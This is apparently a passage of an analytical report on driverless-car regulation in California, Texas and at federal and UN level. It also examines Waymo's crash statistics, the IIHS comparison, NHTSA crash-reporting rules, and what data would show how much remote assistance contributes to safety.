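The UN's forum on vehicle regulations has drawn up global rules on automated driving systems, with a vote planned for June 2026. They require a company to have a safety management system, present a safety case and monitor its vehicles in use. One version is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, as European countries and Japan do. That version binds only the countries that apply it and normally takes effect some months after adoption, so it is unlikely to have shaped any service running in 2026. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Morrison called the framework a starting point but "not nearly robust enough" for American rules, which need objective tests. He believed the Europeans had already adopted it.

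### What companies and cities object to

The companies' complaints about California mostly concern scope and secrecy. Besides the dispute over clearing an area, commenters worried that outside experts helping the department review a safety case would see confidential material. The department answered that contracts would protect it, according to Inside Global Tech, a technology law blog. The blog also notes that the department must be satisfied that a vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk", a term the regulations don't define. A company can therefore meet every numbered requirement and still not know whether it will get a permit. The criticism is fair, though a precise definition would be hard to write while nobody agrees on how to measure the risk.

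Companies also have to follow different rules in each state, and Morrison presents a national performance standard as the remedy. A national standard makes sense for driving skills, since pedestrians in Phoenix are much like those in Atlanta, but it makes less sense for emergency response, where the company has to work with a particular fire department and its radios, maps and dispatchers.

Cities complain that they do the work without having a say. Texas cities can't set any rules. In California, a company must tell local authorities in writing which roads its cars will use, at what times and from what date, but cities can't veto the plan. California cities' new power to clear an area applies only in emergencies. A city that wanted fewer cars outside a hospital, for example, would have to ask the company or the state.

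Different rules in each city could make a regional service unworkable, and Texas officials have defended their ban on city rules on those grounds. But a state can keep control of permits and still let cities recover the cost of towing cars or waking passengers, which is consistent with the strongest arguments on both sides.

Consumer advocates want something stricter. Cooper Lohr of Consumer Reports told Axios that a driving system that can't handle sirens in a crisis should stay off the road until the company proves it can. The Austin case fits neither position well, because the car failed at a basic duty, but officials saw no serious consequence, and human drivers block ambulances too. Nobody seems to have published how often driverless cars and human drivers do this per mile.

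### Whether the rules have changed anything

There is no good evidence yet comparing outcomes before and after the rules took effect. By late November 2026, Texas's licensing rules and California's emergency rules had been in force for about half a year or less, and neither state appears to have published response times or how often emergency vehicles were blocked.

The Texas rules have not visibly slowed expansion. Texas Public Radio found that Tesla had 42 driverless vehicles registered in the state in May and more than 1,500 in November, while Waymo added 771 in six months. With fleets growing this fast, the number of incidents would probably rise even if each car had become safer. Austin's log could show whether the cars have become safer if the companies supplied their mileage in the city.

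California has the clearest example of a regulator changing what the cars do. In November it banned Waymo from driving on freeways, which removed the immediate danger of cars entering closed construction zones. But the ban came after cars had already entered them, and it didn't depend on the new 30-second or two-minute deadlines.

The federal letter also had some effect, by the regulator's own account, though it created no rule. Morrison said several developers had presented plans and that the responses included a recall. In November, Waymo was recalling cars again, partly over how they responded to manual traffic control, so the July meetings had not solved the whole problem.

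The missing evidence can't come from Germany either, because far fewer vehicles have driven there with nobody on board. It is most likely to come from California. If the department published how long companies take to answer emergency calls, how long each immobilised car blocks a road, and how many miles the fleets drive, anyone could check within a year whether the deadlines were working.

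## What the crash record shows about monitoring and intervention

Regulators have published little about how the new rules are working, but federal crash data on driverless cars go back to 2021. Waymo has the largest record and, unlike its competitors, publishes its mileage in detail, so others can calculate its crash rate.

### Waymo's figures

In February 2026 Waymo told Congress that its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers over 127 million miles. That mileage ran through September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). Waymo's safety data page lists a total of 271.3 million miles by June 2026.

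The page shows 95% confidence intervals only in charts, so the intervals in this table are calculated from the crash counts implied by Waymo's percentages. The calculation uses a standard Poisson method for rare events and ignores any uncertainty in the human benchmark.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from average drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
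| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 13 | 286 | 95% | 92–98% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

These figures include every crash, whoever was at fault. The result for serious injuries is based on three Waymo crashes, two in the San Francisco area and one in Phoenix. That count could rise, because Waymo marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the police report in time. Three more serious-injury crashes would lower the reduction to 90%.

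Results for single cities can look stronger than they are. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta. In Los Angeles, average drivers would have had about ten such crashes over the same distance, and a fleet no safer than those drivers would have a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of having none. In Atlanta, average drivers would have had about two, so the chance would be about 1 in 7.

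### Building the human benchmark

Waymo's own researchers developed the method and published it in peer-reviewed journals. They start with police-reported crashes and total mileage in the counties where Waymo operates, and leave out freeways.

The benchmarks for human drivers count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a two-car crash involves two human drivers but usually only one Waymo car. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo with the lower figure would make its crash rate relative to human drivers look nearly 80% higher than it is.

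The researchers then raise the injury benchmark, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. They divide the human rate by 0.68, which increases it by 47%. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries are not corrected this way, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

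Last, they give more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most, since dense areas have more crashes per mile. They can't adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

The benchmark also includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and old cars. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) say that comparing a new car full of sensors with this mixture mostly shows that automatic emergency braking works. Two results count against this. Emergency braking mainly prevents a car from hitting the one in front, but Waymo's largest reduction is at intersections, where its cars had 15 injury crashes and average drivers would have had 404. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer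 than drivers of recent models.

### An independent check

The best outside study is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. It uses federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and has not yet been peer reviewed.

Researchers removed duplicate reports, which cut 1,692 records to 977 incidents. They then excluded events on private property, events with the car under manual control, and contacts too trivial to call a crash, which left 736. After reading the company's description of each, they judged that a reasonable person would have reported 159 of them to the police. Of those, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars.

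Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers (95% interval: 60% to 75%), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower (68% to 89%). The judgement about which crashes people would report is subjective, and the mileage still came from Waymo. But Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage about threefold to account for the entire 68% difference.

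The two studies differ most in San Francisco, where Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and the one from Teoh and colleagues at IIHS is 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes is enough to explain the gap between the benchmarks in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but it explains less than a third of the gap in San Francisco. Most of the rest probably comes from Waymo's weighting toward dense districts, since the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area. The weighting is reasonable because the cars drive in those districts, but Waymo's 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco depends heavily on it. The reduction is 76% against the lower IIHS benchmark, based on only about five Waymo crashes.

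Empty cars also make the injury figures look better, because nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars had no one inside who could be injured. If crashes of empty cars had caused injuries as often as crashes of occupied ones, the 81% reduction would shrink to about 74%. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that its reduction in crashes that deploy airbags is just as large.

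*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data, so it can include every company that files federal reports. Its results on intersection crashes point the same way as Waymo's, but the mix doesn't show how often a company's vehicles crash. There is no good public estimate of that for companies other than Waymo.

### The federal reporting order

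Almost all of this research depends on one federal order, which NHTSA first issued in 2021 to find safety defects, not to measure crash rates. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028.

The order applies to crashes on public roads if the driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A company has five days to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle needed towing. Other crashes go into a monthly report if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below that amount, the company has to report only if its car was the only vehicle involved or struck something. Fines can reach $27,874 a day for each violation.

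Earlier versions gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes and required them to report damage of any amount. The higher threshold removes many minor crashes from the record. Waymo estimates that 41% of its reported collisions changed the speed of either vehicle by less than 1 mph. But the change also makes reports harder to compare over time, because a fall after June 2025 may reflect the new rule rather than better driving.

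The threshold also means that a robotaxi company may not have to report it when a driver lightly bumps a robotaxi that has stopped for no good reason. A cluster of such bumps could be an early sign that a monitor stops cars too readily.

Federal records list 797 Waymo crashes in six months, according to Infobae, but that total is hard to interpret without the mileage. NHTSA also warns that the totals in its charts can exceed the actual number of crashes, because several companies may report the same one.

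Companies may claim confidentiality for the software version, whether the car was inside its operating domain, and the written description of the crash. Tesla claimed it for the descriptions to keep crashes that happened under remote control from public view. The field for operator type doesn't separate remote advice from remote driving, so readers can't tell from it whether a remote agent played any part in a crash. In the IIHS sample, every report that listed the operator as "none" came from Waymo, which uses remote assistance, and every report that listed only a remote operator came from Cruise.

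A company's monitoring also affects how many crashes it reports, because it only has to report those it has received some information about. A company with poor collision detection may therefore look safer than one that records every scrape. Consumer Reports criticised the 2025 amendment for doing little about crashes that companies fail to report. In its *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension* (2026), the group urged the agency to ensure that no safety-critical incident goes unreported because of how a manufacturer chooses to access its vehicles' data.

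### Failures without a crash

NHTSA confirmed in a May 2026 notice that the reporting duties apply only to crashes. Most failures involving monitoring and remote agents therefore fall outside the order unless a crash occurs.

| Event | Crash report due? | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| 1,593 stoppages in the San Francisco blackout | No | The state utilities commission asked |
| Cars passing stopped school buses in Austin | No | Cameras on the buses |
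| Six cars entering freeway construction zones in Phoenix | No | Waymo's recall notice |
| Ambulance blocked in Austin | No | A bystander's video |
| Near misses | No | Usually not at all |
| Number of assistance requests | No | Companies withhold it |

The construction-zone events in Phoenix led to a recall, but the federal data contained no Waymo incident there related to freeway construction, according to *Data*, an Arizona news article on the company's record in the city. Waymo's own crash comparison excludes freeways because the company has too few miles on them.

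Philip Koopman told Infobae that aggregate safety dashboards can work as public relations that play down edge cases, embarrassing traffic jams and minor incidents. Crash rates do leave these out, though the reduction in injuries is still real. California's new reports of immobilisations and hard braking should supply some of the missing information, but only for that state.

### The car, its staff and its streets in one number

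Waymo's crash rate is the combined result of the driving system, the monitors, the remote agents, and the company's decisions about where and when its cars run. Waymo credits remote assistance with helping it to expand safely, and the crash figures include whatever the agents contributed. A simple model shows why nobody can work out that contribution from the total:

crashes per million miles = *h*(1 − *qr*) + *c*

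Here *h* is the number of situations per million miles that would end in a crash without help. *q* is the share of these situations in which the car requests help or a monitor raises an alert, *r* is the share of those requests and alerts for which the right help arrives in time, and *c* is the number of crashes that interventions cause.

Suppose one fleet has an *h* of 0.7 crashes per million miles and remote help prevents none of them, while another has an *h* of 3.5 and help prevents 80% of them. If interventions cause no crashes, both fleets have 0.7 crashes per million miles, close to Waymo's rate of injury crashes. But if a network failure cuts off the agents, the first fleet's rate stays at 0.7 and the second's rises to 3.5, nearly as high as Waymo's benchmark for human drivers.

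For ordinary collisions, Waymo is probably much closer to the first fleet. Its biggest improvement is at intersections, where Waymo's researchers found a 96% reduction in injury crashes over 56.7 million miles (95% interval: 87% to 99%). These crashes usually develop within a second or two, too fast for a remote agent to help, so the low crash rate is good evidence for the driving system but weak evidence for remote assistance. When remote assistance fails, the usual result is a blocked street or an illegal manoeuvre.

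Monitoring is most likely to affect rear-end collisions, because a needless stop can cause one. Among the common crash types, these are also where Waymo has improved least, with 88 injury crashes against an expected 169. In the IIHS study, other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than human drivers' cars, but the uncertainty interval includes no difference. Waymo's car was stationary in 28 of its 64 crashes. Some of those cars may have been waiting for an agent's answer, but the study doesn't separate them from cars stopped at red lights.

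Decisions in the operations centre also affect the comparison with human drivers. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo sensibly took its cars off the road while many people kept driving. The human benchmark can therefore include dangerous hours when the fleet was not operating.

A total over many years also hides the effects of software changes. Suppose a faulty release had doubled the injury rate for two months in autumn 2025, when the fleet drove about 2 million miles a week. Those miles are about 6% of the total, so the overall rate would have risen only from 0.67 to 0.71 per million miles. The 95% interval around Waymo's rate is about 0.58 to 0.78, so nobody could have detected the fault from the total. Waymo acknowledges that it pools its releases, and says it uses separate tests to judge whether a new release is safe enough before putting it on the road.

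### What a clean record can prove

Waymo doesn't publish a count of serious injuries resulting from remote agents' mistakes, but suppose there had been none in 127 million miles. If the true rate is *λ* per mile, the chance of no such injury in *n* miles is e<sup>−*λn*</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when *λn* = −ln 0.05, or about 3. So after *n* miles without an event, the rate could still be as high as 3/*n* at 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three.

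Even if Waymo's cars drove 127 million miles without a serious injury from bad advice, the true rate could still be as high as one per 42 million miles. The cars now drive more than 4 million miles a week, so that rate would mean one such injury about every ten weeks. A clean record over 271.3 million miles would lower the limit to one per 90 million.

Fatal crashes are so rare that comparing their rates takes a very large number of miles. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. Even 127 million miles without a death would not quite be enough to show, at 95% confidence, that a fleet does better than that. *Data* also describes a fatal crash involving a Waymo car in September 2025. A motorcyclist rode into the back of the Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit him and drove off. Waymo says it has driven too few miles to publish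 a separate rate for fatal crashes.

The rule also assumes that events are independent and that the risk stays the same. Neither assumption holds for a common-cause failure. Millions of miles without incident are little evidence of how a fleet would cope with an earthquake, because each earthquake counts as only one test. Even if a company had handled ten citywide emergencies without serious harm, the risk of serious harm in the next one could still be about one in four.

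### Data that would separate the contributions

Driving more miles would be too slow a way to test whether a better alert prevents crashes. If the alert cut injury crashes by 10%, Waymo would need to drive about 2.2 billion miles with it and the same distance without it to have an 80% chance of confirming that reduction at 95% confidence. At 4 million miles a week, that would take about 21 years.

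Data on the interventions themselves would give answers much sooner. Requests per mile, sorted by type and by whether the answer changed what the car did, would show how much the cars rely on people. Response times would show how often help comes too late, if companies published the slowest 1% as well as the median. Reviewers could measure how often advice is wrong by checking a sample of answers, and only about 9,500 would be needed to measure a 1% error rate to within 0.2 percentage points.

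*q* is the hardest part to measure, because a car that fails to detect a problem sends no request to count. Companies would have to search their recordings for these missed problems with a separate detector, as with the school buses.

Researchers would also need to compare outcomes with and without an intervention, but they can't withhold help from a car in danger to see what happens. They can instead replay the recording in a simulator with the agent's answer removed. They can also compare cars that waited longer than others only because the agents were busy. If cars that sent the same request on similar streets did equally well after 5 seconds and after 60, response time matters less than companies and regulators assume. The comparison has to exclude events such as blackouts, which make the agents busy and the streets dangerous at the same time.

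Waymo could already run one such test. Since the blackout, it has let cars in a marked area cross dark signals with fewer confirmations from agents, so it could compare crossings made with and without a confirmation. It would need many crossings, because even 7,000 without a crash, about as many as its cars made on the day of the blackout, would not rule out a risk of one crash in 2,300 crossings.

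Changes to the federal order could supply some of the missing data. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require monthly mileage for each location, and to record whether the driving system, a person on board or a remote operator was driving just before the impact, with remote assistance as a separate category. IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. The changes would make it possible to compare companies and to properly count crashes that happen under remote driving. But the order would still cover only crashes, so regulators would have to separately collect data on how often vehicles request help, how quickly operators respond and how often their answers are wrong.
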